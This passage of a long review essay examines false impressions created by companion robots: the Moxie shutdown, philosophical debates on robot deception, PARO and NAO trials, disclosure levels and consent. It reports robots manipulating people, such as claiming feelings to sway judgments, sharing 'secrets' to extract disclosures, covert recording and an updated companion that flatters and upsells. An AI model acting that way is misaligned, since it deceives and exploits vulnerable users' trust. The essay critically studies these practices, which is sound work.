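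In 2024, children who owned the robot Moxie learned how much a companion can depend on its maker. The American company Embodied designed Moxie to help children practise social and emotional skills. The robot was about a foot tall, with large green eyes and a soft blue body, and cost 799 dollars. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reports that Embodied made it specifically with autistic children in mind. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *I don't Want You to Die* that it reached tens of thousands of American families. They add that companies market such robots to parents as "always patient, always present", and call them friends or companions more readily than robots.

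Moxie's conversation depended on a language model that ran on servers outside the child's home. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* reported that the servers would go offline within days of the shutdown announcement, four years after the robot's release. According to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, a prospective backer had withdrawn at short notice. Embodied, Moxie's maker, offered no refunds, except perhaps for orders placed in the previous 30 days. AppleInsider reported that families on payment plans still had to pay.

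Parents had to tell their children that Moxie would stop working. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father tells his daughter that the company has run out of money, that somebody might buy it and make Moxie work again, and that she should play with the robot as much as she can. Longreads (2026), presenting a story by Sara Harrison for MIT Technology Review, quotes a child who wailed "I don't want her to leave" and a parent who hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye.

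Embodied provided a letter to help parents explain the closure. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's announcements and users' online reactions, and concluded that it had left parents to do the emotional and technical work of ending the relationship. They contrast this with the care that companies put into a child's first meetings with a robot. The OpenMoxie project offered a way to keep basic functions running from a family's own computer, but Yang and colleagues note that it required programming skills most families lacked.

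The closure exposed a false impression of permanence. A child could see Moxie on the shelf and reasonably think her friend was there, when much of what she knew as Moxie was a service that somebody had to keep paying for. One participant in a survey by Yang and colleagues advised parents to explain that Moxie is not a living thing. That explanation would not have corrected the impression, since a child who knows that machines do not grow old and die may expect Moxie to last longer than a pet. She would also need to know that Moxie could stop working while its body was undamaged.

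It is unclear how many children were badly affected. When Yang and colleagues searched social media, they found only 11 different videos directly about the shutdown. Most families never post such videos, and those who do may choose the most dramatic moments. The researchers showed four of the clips to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. The participants most often named the company and were almost evenly divided over whether service should continue after a closure. One thought it "insane" that developers had made a robot that more or less simulated death. The participants were onlookers, so their answers don't show how the children fared in the following months.

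Other evidence suggests that attachment to a robot can last for years. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 19 families who had been given an educational reading robot. Four years later, 18 still had it, although the children had outgrown its purpose, and many families still charged it or displayed it in a meaningful place. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, some owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). The paper also warns that people could feel a similar loss if an update changed a companion's character enough, even if its maker was still in business.

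The father's hope that someone would rescue Moxie was honest, but it may have made the loss harder to accept. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who thought a change to their chatbot was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while those who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. That study was of chatbot users, and a child cannot repair a server, but she can keep asking when Moxie will wake up.

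A robot's farewell can also mislead. When the servers behind Jibo, an earlier home robot, were about to close, the robot told its owners so, thanked them and performed a last dance. That message at least explained what would happen. In a video reported in Futurism's *Blue Screen* (2025), a crying child was losing a talking device. The device told her that it would miss her and would "always remember the happy times" with her, and promised that it would always be cheering for her, wherever it was.

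## When a false impression wrongs or harms the user

A care home resident who thinks that PARO, a robot seal, loves her may have a happier afternoon because of it. Some philosophers think this comfort is worth little because she is mistaken about its source, and that offering it is disrespectful. Others would first ask whether the mistake harms her. The answer also depends on whether she would enjoy PARO just as much if she knew what it was.

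### Comfort based on a mistake

The best-known case against robot companions for older people comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*. Their main argument has four steps:

1. Robots cannot care about anyone. Caring includes responses such as shedding tears for a friend, which make sense only from someone who shares human frailty.
2. People who feel loved by a robot are therefore mistaken about it, either consciously or in their automatic reactions.
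3. Most people want to be loved and to have friends. Merely believing that they are loved would not satisfy them.
4. The robot leaves this wish unmet, however happy the person feels. Anyone who sets out to create the illusion treats the person as an object to be manipulated.

The third step draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a much better life. Sparrow and Sparrow think most people would refuse to live in it, because they might be happier there but would be no better off.

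They add a second argument, that "we have a duty to see the world as it is". On this view, failing in this duty is a minor moral failure, and prolonging someone else's deception is also bad. The argument does not apply well to a person with severe dementia, because she cannot have a duty to keep in mind a fact that she is unable to remember. At most, the duty falls on the people around her, who may have good reasons to leave a mistake uncorrected.

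The claim about what people want has some support. Most respondents in the survey by Berridge and colleagues were uncomfortable with the idea of a carer letting them believe an artificial companion was human. But Nozick's machine replaces a whole life, whereas a session with PARO may last a quarter of an hour. A woman can want real love and also want to feel less frightened this evening, and a robot might help with that fear.

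Sparrow and Sparrow go further and say that such robots harm people, but this does not follow from the four steps. If nobody visits the resident, PARO has not taken any company away from her. She is worse off if her mistake leads her to give something up, for example by no longer phoning her sister because PARO is company enough. Sparrow and Sparrow say that people who are wrong about the world cannot fulfil their wishes, because those wishes are about the real world. On that reasoning, whether PARO harms the resident depends largely on what she does because of her belief.

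### Deception judged by its effects

Sharkey and Sharkey hold that deception by a robot is wrong when it harms individuals or society, regardless of anyone's intentions. Sorell and Draper, by contrast, object to deception when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own ends.

A premise of the argument is that people act on what they believe about a robot, sometimes in harmful ways. A child who thinks a robot is her friend may tell it secrets, or come to prefer its constant agreement to the company of other children. An education authority that thinks a robot understands pupils may put it in charge of a class. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that a robot looking after children could distinguish a child using scissors for a craft project from one poking them into a toaster.

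This test permits harmless fun without excusing dangerous but well-intentioned designs. However, some harms that Sharkey and Sharkey discuss do not depend on deception. They warn against leaving babies with robots for long periods, and cite research on children in Romanian orphanages and on infant monkeys raised with wire or cloth "mothers". These infants suffered because they lacked company and care. A baby left with a robot all day would lack them too, even if the robot had no lifelike cues.

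The test also misses cases where someone is wronged but not harmed. Suppose a widower's robot reads him affectionate messages written by a language model, and his family lets him believe that his grandson writes them. He enjoys the messages and never finds out. He could still reasonably object if he knew, just as he could object to a nurse who secretly read his diary and put it back. Sparrow and Sparrow's appeal to respect explains this objection better than a count of harms does.

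### Appropriate emotional responses

Coeckelbergh, in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), separates the complaint about emotional robots into three claims and disputes each of them.

The first claim is that these robots intend to deceive. Coeckelbergh replies that current robots have no intentions, and that their designers usually want to make communication easier. The second claim is that robots' emotions are not real. If this means the emotions are artificially generated, Coeckelbergh agrees but asks why it should matter, since people also respond to artificial characters in films and games. If it means the emotions do not express an inner self, the critic is assuming that human emotions do. Coeckelbergh points out that some Eastern traditions do not assume such a self, and that the ideal of emotional authenticity is fairly recent and comes from Romanticism.

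The third claim is that robots pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. This claim depends on a sharp division between what a robot is and how it appears. Coeckelbergh rejects that division here, as he does in his later comparison with stage magic. He also thinks it is paternalistic for philosophers to tell someone who gets on well with a robot that the experience is an illusion.

He suggests that robots' emotional responses should be appropriate to the situation, whether or not they are authentic. Nobody can write down in advance what is appropriate, so people and robots have to learn it in practice. People can use this standard to identify faults without settling whether robots have feelings. For example, the robot head Furhat smiled at random during a sad story, which would have been inappropriate even if it had felt something.

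But a response can suit the occasion and still be part of a deception. A robot companion might offer a widow gentle condolences while it records her grief for an advertiser. An observer who judged only the robot's manner would find nothing wrong.

Sparrow and Sparrow also answer the charge of paternalism, by proposing that older people make the decision themselves. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group studies a question at length, hears from experts on different sides and then votes. The organisers would have to offer realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers, because a choice between a robot and nobody would misrepresent the options. Sparrow and Sparrow expect the group would reject most proposed uses of robots in aged care.

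In practice, Coeckelbergh is more cautious than his arguments might suggest. He advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid, for now, provoking the complaint about deception, and he shares Sparrow and Sparrow's objection to using robots to reduce human contact.

### Hiding as betrayal

Danaher's ethical behaviourism holds that behaviour is the best evidence of friendship. On this view, the serious wrong is using a robot's warmth to hide something, which Danaher calls betrayal. The warmth itself is not usually a problem.

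The account of betrayal comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. A purchase is a thin relation, limited by the terms of a contract. Friendships and families are thick relations, held together by a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, and it typically involves a third party, as an affair does.

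Danaher argues that a companion robot can enter a thick relationship with its user by sharing experiences with her, laughing with her and helping her. If it then secretly records her for its maker, it betrays her, which is worse than similar spying by a device that never seemed to be her friend. The maker cannot defend the robot as loyal to the company, because the company is outside the relationship.

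This argument works only if the friendship was real. Danaher acknowledges the irony and says that people who regard all relationships with robots as fake cannot easily explain why a robot's betrayal is especially harmful.

Critics have a simpler explanation, though. A confidence trickster who befriends a pensioner to steal her savings was never her friend, but the pretence makes the theft worse because he used it to gain her trust. A company that uses a robot's warmth to obtain secrets does something similar. Critics can therefore condemn hidden recording as strongly as Danaher does without accepting that robots can be friends. Danaher also mentions a legal alternative that does not require friendship. The fiduciary duty of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients might extend to robots or the companies that control them.

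### A companion that changes overnight

In an invented case, a retired teacher named Ruth has talked to her companion robot every day for two years. It asks about her garden, remembers her sister's illness and tells her when it thinks she is wrong. One Monday night its maker installs an update. On Tuesday the robot is as cheerful as ever, but it agrees with everything she says and keeps mentioning a more expensive subscription.

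Until the update, the robot behaved consistently, and Ruth had good grounds for thinking of it as a friend. A defender of Danaher's theory could say that the friendship was real and ended on Monday night, much as a human friendship may end when a brain injury changes someone's character. But for two years the robot's maker could have rewritten the robot at will, a power no company has over a human friend. Ruth could not have discovered this by watching the robot, though she might have found it in the terms of service.

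Ruth could not have learned who would control the robot the following week by checking more of its behaviour, as Danaher recommends. Two years of kindness are also weak evidence of loyalty, because loyalty includes how a friend acts when someone else wants them to act differently. In Danaher's terms, the robot's friendship was incomplete, because Ruth had never seen whether it would put her interests before its maker's.

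Whether the maker betrayed Ruth depends partly on what it had told her. If it had explained clearly that it could change the robot's character at any time, she knew about the risk, although she could still object to how the maker used this power. If it had advertised the robot as a friend for life, it concealed one of the most important facts about it. The power to change a robot is not wrong in itself, since Ruth would presumably welcome an update that stopped the robot giving bad advice about her medicine.

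### Which harms researchers have measured

Critics most often mention five harms. Researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

| Claimed harm | What researchers have measured | What they would still need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Attachment to a robot, by questionnaire over four weeks; whether families kept a robot for years | Whether people cope worse when the robot is gone |
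| Overtrust | How often people follow a robot's wrong answers or directions in experiments | How often patients and pupils come to harm this way in ordinary use |
| Less human contact | Talk and interaction with staff around robot sessions | Visits and staff hours over months or years |
| Loss of dignity | Opinions, in surveys, interviews and focus groups | Whether carers treat people with less respect after a robot arrives |
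| Less trust between people | Only trust in the robot itself | Whether someone whom a robot has deceived trusts other people less |

The best evidence is for overtrust, because experimenters can arrange for a robot to be wrong and count how many people follow it. Dependence is harder to study. A person may be fond of a robot and still manage well without it, so a high attachment score does not show dependence.

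Sparrow and Sparrow base their prediction about human contact on staffing costs, which made up 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. They expect managers to use robots to replace workers, even if designers meant the robots to assist them. They point out that cleaners often provide much of a resident's human contact, so a robot vacuum cleaner could leave someone lonelier without deceiving anyone.

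False impressions could make this worse if relatives or managers think a robot is meeting a resident's need for company. Short trials can't detect this. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* summarises a study in which 30 residents received either PARO or a stuffed lion. They talked more to PARO than to the lion, and both groups interacted more with staff. The results of the sessions are encouraging, but managers did not have to decide whether to cut staff because of them. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, cites two studies in which PARO reduced feelings of loneliness, which a family could take as a reason to visit less.

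Dignity is difficult to measure because people disagree about what it consists of. Sparrow and Sparrow hold that it depends partly on recognition by other people. When a resident tells a cleaner where she wants her chair, the cleaner takes her wishes seriously. A robot could move the chair to the same place without giving her that recognition. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, looks at objective elements of welfare instead of happiness, and concludes that a future in which robots provided all the care would be a dystopia. If this is right, a questionnaire about mood could miss the loss.

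Sætra worries that deceptive robots could harm even people who may never own one, by eroding trust between human beings. People who discover that they have been deceived could become less willing to trust again. Trust could also erode without anyone noticing the deception. If robots exploit friendly signals, people who respond less to such signals have an advantage, so culture and evolution may gradually favour distrust.

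Sætra has no data on either process and calls for research. One objection to the first is that someone deceived by a robot may learn to distrust only robots. Sætra replies that when institutions become unreliable, people can lose trust in strangers and even in their families. Whether robots would have this effect is unknown. Researchers could have a robot deceive half the participants in an experiment, reveal the deception, and then ask everyone to entrust money to a human stranger. If the deceived group entrusted less, that would be some evidence that being deceived by a robot reduces trust in people. The evolutionary process would take far too long to observe.

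Trials have also found harms that are not in the table. *Social robots in advanced dementia* describes a Spanish trial in which people with dementia had therapy sessions with robots. According to *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, nursing home residents who worked with the humanoid robot NAO had worse delusions and lower scores on a test of mental state than a control group. The NAO group had only 30 people and the researchers measured many outcomes, so these differences may be due to chance. The delusion scale also covers beliefs unrelated to robots, so a worse score does not mean that people thought NAO was alive. The trial excluded anyone who was afraid of the robot, so it could have missed some of the distress that robots cause in ordinary use.

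### Whether the benefit needs the false belief

Sparrow and Sparrow's argument would be much weaker if people could benefit from robots without being mistaken about them. In a footnote, they accept that robots might amuse people who have no illusions about them, but they compare this to having an interesting view from a window and doubt that it would make a large or lasting difference.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran the most relevant trial, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to groups so that residents would not come across another group's robot. In nine homes, 138 people received PARO, the robotic seal. In ten homes, 140 people received the same toy with its robotic features switched off. The other 137 people, in nine homes, had their usual care.

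Sessions took place three times a week for ten weeks. A research assistant introduced the seal with a fixed script, left the resident alone with it for 15 minutes, and then collected it. Earlier studies had used a person to encourage interaction, which made it hard to tell whether the robot or the person caused any benefit. Moyle and colleagues filmed the residents and coded how long they showed each emotion or behaviour.

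The table shows the differences after ten weeks. The numbers are standardised effects, and the researchers treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. They could compare engagement with the seal only between the two groups that had one.

| Outcome | PARO compared with switched-off PARO | PARO compared with usual care | Switched-off PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not compared | Not compared |
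| Positive talk involving the seal | More (0.29) | Not compared | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Neutral mood | No significant difference | Less (0.18) | Less (0.20) |
| Agitation, from video | No significant difference | Less (0.12) | No significant difference |
| Agitation, rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

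PARO's movements and sounds held people's attention, but after ten weeks the trial detected little added effect on mood. In the first week, PARO produced more pleasure than the switched-off version (0.59), but by the fifth week this difference was no longer significant. No benefit remained five weeks after the sessions ended. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be a reasonable choice when money is short.

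The result does not prove that the two versions work equally well. The estimated difference in pleasure was 0.79 points in PARO's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.74. That interval includes 1.12 points, PARO's advantage over usual care, so the data are consistent with either a worthwhile benefit from the robotic features or none.

PARO may also have had an adverse effect. In the fifth week, people who had it showed more anger than either of the other groups. The videos suggested that the difference came from a few people who were angry about events around the robot, such as being interrupted or having PARO taken away.

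Meta-analyses show similarly mixed results. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* reports one by Ong and colleagues, covering 14 studies with 1,256 participants. Robots and lifelike dolls improved positive mood (0.43), social interaction (0.49) and agitation (0.38), but not anxiety, depression or quality of life. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) pooled five trials with 472 people and also found no significant effect on quality of life (0.15, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.71). Only seven of the 20 studies in *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* checked whether benefits lasted.

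These results only weakly support Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction that robots would make people feel better without making their lives better. The intervals are wide, and scales for quality of life in dementia, which rely heavily on signs of comfort and mood, do not measure whether someone is really loved.

The trials also do not show whether the benefit depends on a false belief. Moyle and colleagues varied what the seal did but did not measure what residents believed about it. A resident may take a motionless seal for a sleeping animal, just as some people with dementia take ordinary dolls for babies, while another may watch PARO move and know that it is a machine.

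A simple model makes the problem clearer. Let *D* be the difference in pleasure between the two versions, *m* the part that comes directly from movement and sound, and *b* the extra pleasure of someone who believes that the seal is alive. If *p₁* is the share of people who believe this about the moving seal and *p₀* the share who believe it about the still one, then:

D = m + (p₁ − p₀) × b

The trial estimated *D* at 0.79. Suppose half the residents believed the moving seal was alive and a fifth believed this about the still one. Then 0.79 = *m* + 0.3*b*. The belief could contribute nothing (*m* = 0.79, *b* = 0) or account for the whole difference (*m* = 0, *b* ≈ 2.6). These shares are invented, but the real ones would still leave one equation with two unknowns.

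A better trial would vary what residents are told as well as how the robot behaves. Some residents would receive a moving PARO and others a still one, and at every session a carer would tell the same half of each group that it was a robot. The researchers would also ask residents during the session what they believed PARO was, since some would forget what they had been told. If the residents who understood that PARO was a robot enjoyed it as much as the others did, that would be evidence against Sparrow and Sparrow's second step.

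Some people seem to enjoy robots without thinking that they are alive, like the participants in the study by Pu and colleagues who knowingly played along with PARO. Neuroscience News' *Introducing a Protocol for Using Robotic Pets in Memory Care* reports a study in which all the participants seemed aware that a robot dog was not a live animal. One of them, who had difficulty communicating, watched the dog in silence for most of the session and then said, "I like that dog. When he likes me." This person may have believed that the dog could like someone, even while knowing that it was not alive.

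## Design choices that raise or lower the risk

If people can enjoy a robot without being mistaken about it, designers and carers can try to correct the mistake without spoiling the enjoyment. They can change the robot's body, movements or words, or what people say about it. Researchers have tested only some of these changes, mostly with children, and several of the most discussed ideas are still proposals.

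### Body and movement

Making a robot look like a machine probably gives little protection against deception. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which children attributed similar biological traits, psychological traits and intelligence to a humanlike robot and a machinelike one. In *Perceptions of intelligence & sentience shape children's interactions with robot reading companions*, children who read a book with one of three different robots saw the robots as intelligent enough to listen and follow the story. People can also feel sympathy for robots made of hard materials, such as the 13 hard plastic and metal robots among the 21 in the dementia studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed. One participant told the hard-shelled robot Sanne, "I feel bad for you that you have to be inside a shell."

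Movement may matter more than physical likeness. In one of the dementia studies, people noticed that a robot dog's size and weight were wrong for a real dog, but found it more realistic when it turned its head. Designers cannot solve this by choosing simpler movements, because people read intentions into almost anything that moves. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people read intentions into a moving stick.

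A more practical rule, though untested, would be to keep robot movements that give users accurate information and drop those that only imitate life. A head that turns towards whoever the camera is following shows people where the robot is looking, whereas simulated breathing gives them no useful information.

### Four levels of claimed human likeness

A robot's wording is easier to change than its body. Babel and colleagues sort robots and other AI systems into four levels by what the systems claim about themselves, regardless of what users read into them. The lowest level makes no such claims, and each higher level adds one: first humanlikeness (looking, moving or speaking like a person), then agency (pursuing goals independently), then selfhood (having emotions, desires or a lasting identity). The table applies the levels to a robot coach whose patient has just finished a tenth arm lift.

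| Level | What the robot claims | The coach's message |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no deception | Nothing humanlike, so it does not speak | A screen shows "10 of 10. Rest for 60 seconds." |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | "That's ten. I'm just a robot, but your therapist's plan says to rest now." |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, with no reminder and no mention of feelings | "That's ten. Rest now. I've decided we'll try twelve tomorrow." |
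| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "That's ten! I'm so proud of you. I'll be sad if you skip tomorrow." |

Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be standard for most uses and Level 2 needs a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits. They would allow Level 3 only in rare, life-threatening cases, for example when human help is on its way to a suicidal person and the robot tells them it will miss them.

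A single sentence can change a robot's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3. If it adds that it is joking and that robots cannot love, it drops to Level 1.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is less clear. One of the paper's Level 2 examples is a coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!", yet claims to have beliefs belong to Level 3. Another is an educational robot that tells a child "I learn so much when you read to me!" If the robot learns nothing from the reading, the statement is false, whatever its level.

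The scale also covers only one source of false impressions, humanlike features. A screen without them could display a wrong count or conceal a camera and still be at Level 0. A designer who used only this scale could approve a machinelike coach that tells a patient their form is correct without having checked it.

Designers have a reason to prefer the higher levels, because claims of feeling are persuasive. Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which the humanoid robot NAO tried to influence people's guesses about how many jelly beans were in a jar. It had more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it said its computer vision system had counted the beans.

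### Telling children what a robot lacks

Early attempts to tell children the truth about robots seemed to change little. Van Straten and colleagues recount that, after children had met a robot, Turkle and colleagues explained its technology to them and let them control it, but the children still felt companionship with it. Bumby and Dautenhahn found that children who had watched someone program a robot still thought it had feelings and free will. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent or as a Machine*, Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to some children as a friend and to others as a machine. The two groups reported similar views of its mind, although they differed slightly in where they looked.

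Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these explanations had addressed the wrong belief. A child can accept that a robot is a machine built by people and still think it has feelings. They therefore told children specifically that a robot could not think, feel or understand people.

They tested this with 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with NAO, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she described the robot's limits. When NAO asked for a child's favourite colour, for example, she explained that "machines don't like or dislike anything". She also turned NAO around, and it went on talking with its back to the child. The other children heard equally long comments about unrelated subjects, such as fairy tales. NAO said the same things to both groups.

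The table shows the average scores on scales from 1 to 5.

| What the questions measured | Told about the robot's limits | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Whether NAO is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Whether NAO can think, choose and have emotions | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Whether NAO is like the child | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Whether talking to NAO felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust in NAO | 3.89 | 4.33 |
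| Closeness to NAO | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The explanations greatly reduced children's belief that NAO could think and feel, but children who had heard them felt almost as close to it as those who had not. The difference in closeness was the only one that was not statistically significant. In a statement from the University of Amsterdam (2021), van Straten concluded that children might get the benefits of a friendly relationship with a robot without anyone "deceiving" them about its abilities.

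The children answered questions about whether NAO was honest and trustworthy and whether it could keep a secret. The drop in trust is not necessarily bad, because a child who becomes less willing to tell a robot secrets may be judging it more accurately. However, van Straten and colleagues suggest that some children may have thought NAO was withholding the facts that the experimenter had to supply. The children were not asked whether they would believe what NAO taught them, which matters more for a robot teacher.

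The children answered straight after the session, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts. Some may also have been repeating what they had just heard, since they had been told that robots cannot think for themselves and were then asked in one question whether NAO could. The difference was also large on a separate set of questions with less similar wording, so repetition is less likely to be the whole explanation.

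Even this experiment was not fully transparent, because an assistant was controlling NAO remotely and most children did not notice until the researchers explained it afterwards. *The wizard and I* (2022) tested the effect of being open about remote operation with 168 children aged 7 to 10. It reported that children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike, but felt as close to it and trusted it as much as other children did.

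In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not mention this. Children who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less.

The larger sample is probably not the only reason for the new effect on closeness. If closeness had fallen by only 0.14 points, as in the 2020 study, and children's answers had varied as much, an experiment with 276 children would still probably have missed the difference. Perhaps a child takes "I can't feel anything" as a rejection from the robot but as information from an adult. Nobody can tell from these studies, because they did not compare the two speakers in one experiment.

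The 2020 explanations would also need rewriting for current robots. In one demonstration, the experimenter had the child answer "pizza" to a question about food, and the NAO robot could not respond properly because its program contained only sentences about fries and pancakes. A robot with a language model could discuss pizza, so the same demonstration would make it seem to understand.

### Whether teachers and companions need Level 2

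Babel and colleagues suspect that Level 1 is not enough for some robots. A scheduling assistant can keep reminding people that it is a machine and remain just as useful, but they think a robot teacher or therapeutic companion might need to imply agency to do its job. They also describe a problem they call "Santa Claus AI", which is that somebody must decide when and how to tell a child that the system is not a person.

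The evidence that companionship requires deception is weak. The Dutch children still felt close to NAO after an adult had told them repeatedly that it had no mind, which suggests that companionship can continue after children are told what a robot is. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of earlier experiments, links closeness to a robot's responsiveness, role and emotional style of interaction. At least responsiveness does not require false claims, since a robot can answer promptly and remember the rules of a child's favourite game while admitting that it does not enjoy playing.

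In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the robot's own disclosure reduced closeness. Adults can also find honest answers unsatisfying. When the robot head Furhat told older adults truthfully that it had no favourite book, one complained that the conversation became weird.

The two Pepper studies do not show whether a robot coach needs to imply agency (Level 2). In one, people who watched the coaches but did not exercise with them liked the less deceptive one almost as much. In the other, the friendly lines that increased repetitions had the robot claim feelings or preferences, which is Level 3. A direct test would give patients or pupils the same robot at Level 1 or Level 2 for several weeks and measure how much they exercised or learned. Until then, the need for Level 2 is a hypothesis, and makers should not use it to justify a Level 2 design.

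### Why disclosure can fail

People with dementia may forget a disclosure, and repeating it could distress someone attached to the robot. Other people remember it without understanding it, as Jayathilake and Ma found with young children and chatbot disclaimers.

People can also understand a disclosure and respond socially anyway. In the Dutch experiment, children who had been told about NAO's limits scored only 1.60 for believing that it could think and feel, but 3.46 for feeling that they were with a person.

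Being open about how a robot works may affect people differently from listing what it lacks. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports that people accepted a robot more when its behaviour was explainable, legible or predictable. Explainable and legible behaviour also increased trust in its performance and its morals. A robot coach could say, "I count a lift when your wrist passes this line. I can't see whether your shoulder is in the right position." This tells the patient what the feedback means and gives the designer an alternative to praise or a disclaimer about consciousness.

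### Consent and its limits

Babel and colleagues want users or their guardians to consent to every level of deception. They reject consent buried in a user agreement and propose a conversation between the user and the robot. It would cover who has a stake in the robot, what the robot is for, what methods it may use to influence the user and what could go wrong, with examples of each.

Berzuk and colleagues doubt that information is enough. Their argument has three parts:

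1. Social robots trigger responses that may be partly innate. Even infants follow a robot's gaze, so an informed adult may be unable to switch these responses off.
2. A physical robot can provoke stronger reactions than a character on a screen. People in one study felt more sympathy for a robot in distress than for a virtual character.
3. Robots have abilities that their appearance does not reveal. A sales robot could study a customer's face and public social media posts while it chatted, and adjust its pitch to that person.

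One paper concludes that people may be unable to make a meaningful decision about a robot, however well informed they are. It supports this with cases in which robots influenced people. One robot adapted its script to people's cultural background and got them to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer. Another shared "secrets" of its own and persuaded people to disclose intimate information.

These cases show that robots can influence people, but not that information is useless. Testing whether information helps would require researchers to explain a robot's methods to some participants and not others. In the Dutch experiment, which made a comparison of this kind, information changed what children believed and how much they trusted the robot, but had much less effect on how the encounter felt.

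An involuntary response does not always make consent invalid. People agree to watch sad films knowing they will cry, and an adult can similarly agree to use a robot that will make her fond of it. The problem is greater when that fondness leads her to buy something or reveal a secret, because she may not have expected the robot to affect those decisions. Agreeing to use a charming robot should therefore not count as consent to sales pitches or data collection.

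Some people cannot give informed consent. For the Dutch experiment, van Straten and colleagues obtained consent from schools and parents, asked each child to agree verbally and reminded the children that they could stop. A care home could similarly get consent from a relative and ask the resident at every session whether she wants the robot. If she pushes it away or becomes upset, staff should treat that as a refusal, even if her relative has consented.

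Another weakness of a guardian's consent is that relatives and staff may benefit from a robot that keeps someone quiet, so their interests can differ from that person's. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study by Shamsuddin and colleagues in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with the robot NAO. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. Shamsuddin and colleagues also warned about permanent attachment and a preference for robots over people. An adult deciding for such a child would have to weigh these possible later harms against an immediate improvement that a school could easily see as a success.

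When users cannot understand a robot well enough to protect themselves, its design has to protect them. For young children and people with dementia, this is a reason to leave out hidden recording, pleas for the user to stay and claims that the robot has feelings, even if a parent or relative has signed a consent form.

### Introductions, debriefings and endings

Introducing a robot honestly takes little effort. In one dementia study, staff said, "This is CuDDler. CuDDler is a robotic bear," and asked whether the person would like to get to know it. This tells people what the robot is and lets them decline. It leaves out what the robot can feel, so a carer might add that the robot moves when touched but does not know who is touching it.

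An introduction can also encourage a false belief before the robot arrives. In another study, a teacher told a group of children and care home residents a story about baby seals. The researchers then placed two PARO robots on a table and asked the group whether these objects were living things, baby seals or robots. The question invited people to think about what the objects were, but the story had already suggested baby seals.

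Staff can undo a good introduction by what they say later. In one home, carers got a resident out of bed by telling her that a robot cat was waiting for her. Staff could instead say that the robot cat is in the lounge if she would like to hold it. Using the same words every day may help people who forget, although nobody has shown that it does. The experiment by Kory Westlund and colleagues suggests that changing the introduction alone has little effect on children's beliefs. However, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found that descriptions of a robot's abilities changed how much children wanted to be its friend. The more specific description had the clearer effect, as in the Dutch experiment.

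A debriefing can correct a false impression after a study or a course of lessons. Van Straten and colleagues told whole classes that some children had heard different information from others, that NAO had behaved the same way with everyone and that it could not work on its own. They also showed the children NAO's program and explained that pressing "play" made the robot carry out its instructions. This was a fair way to end the study, but the researchers did not measure what the children believed afterwards. Turkle and colleagues' results suggest that some would still have felt companionship with the robot.

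The end of a session needs planning too. Residents in one study were reluctant to part from Pepper after a short session. A carer who needs to remove a robot dog can say when it will return and explain that its battery needs charging, which is true and reminds the person that it is a machine. Secretly replacing it with an identical one might cause less distress but would add another deception. Before buying a robot that depends on a company's servers, families need to know what will still work if the company closes. None of the studies compares ways of ending use, so these suggestions rest on common sense and cases of distress.

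### Prompts that stop a robot from inventing a life

A robot with a language model can invent a childhood, a holiday or a favourite meal unless something stops it. The easiest place to try to prevent this is the prompt. Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026), in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality*, examined ten studies of such robots that reported their prompt design. Nine prompts gave the robot an identity and six gave it a task. Only two mentioned privacy, although several of the systems stored conversations or user profiles. None described the limits of the robot's body and sensors or required it to disclose that it used a language model.

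Ashok and colleagues propose a template with eight parts:

- **Identity:** the robot's character and social role.
- **Capability boundary:** what it can sense, remember and physically do.
- **Transparency:** whether and how it discloses that it is artificial.
- **Task:** the purpose of the conversation.
- **Failure protocol:** what it does when it is uncertain or something goes wrong.
- **Privacy:** what it may collect, store and use.
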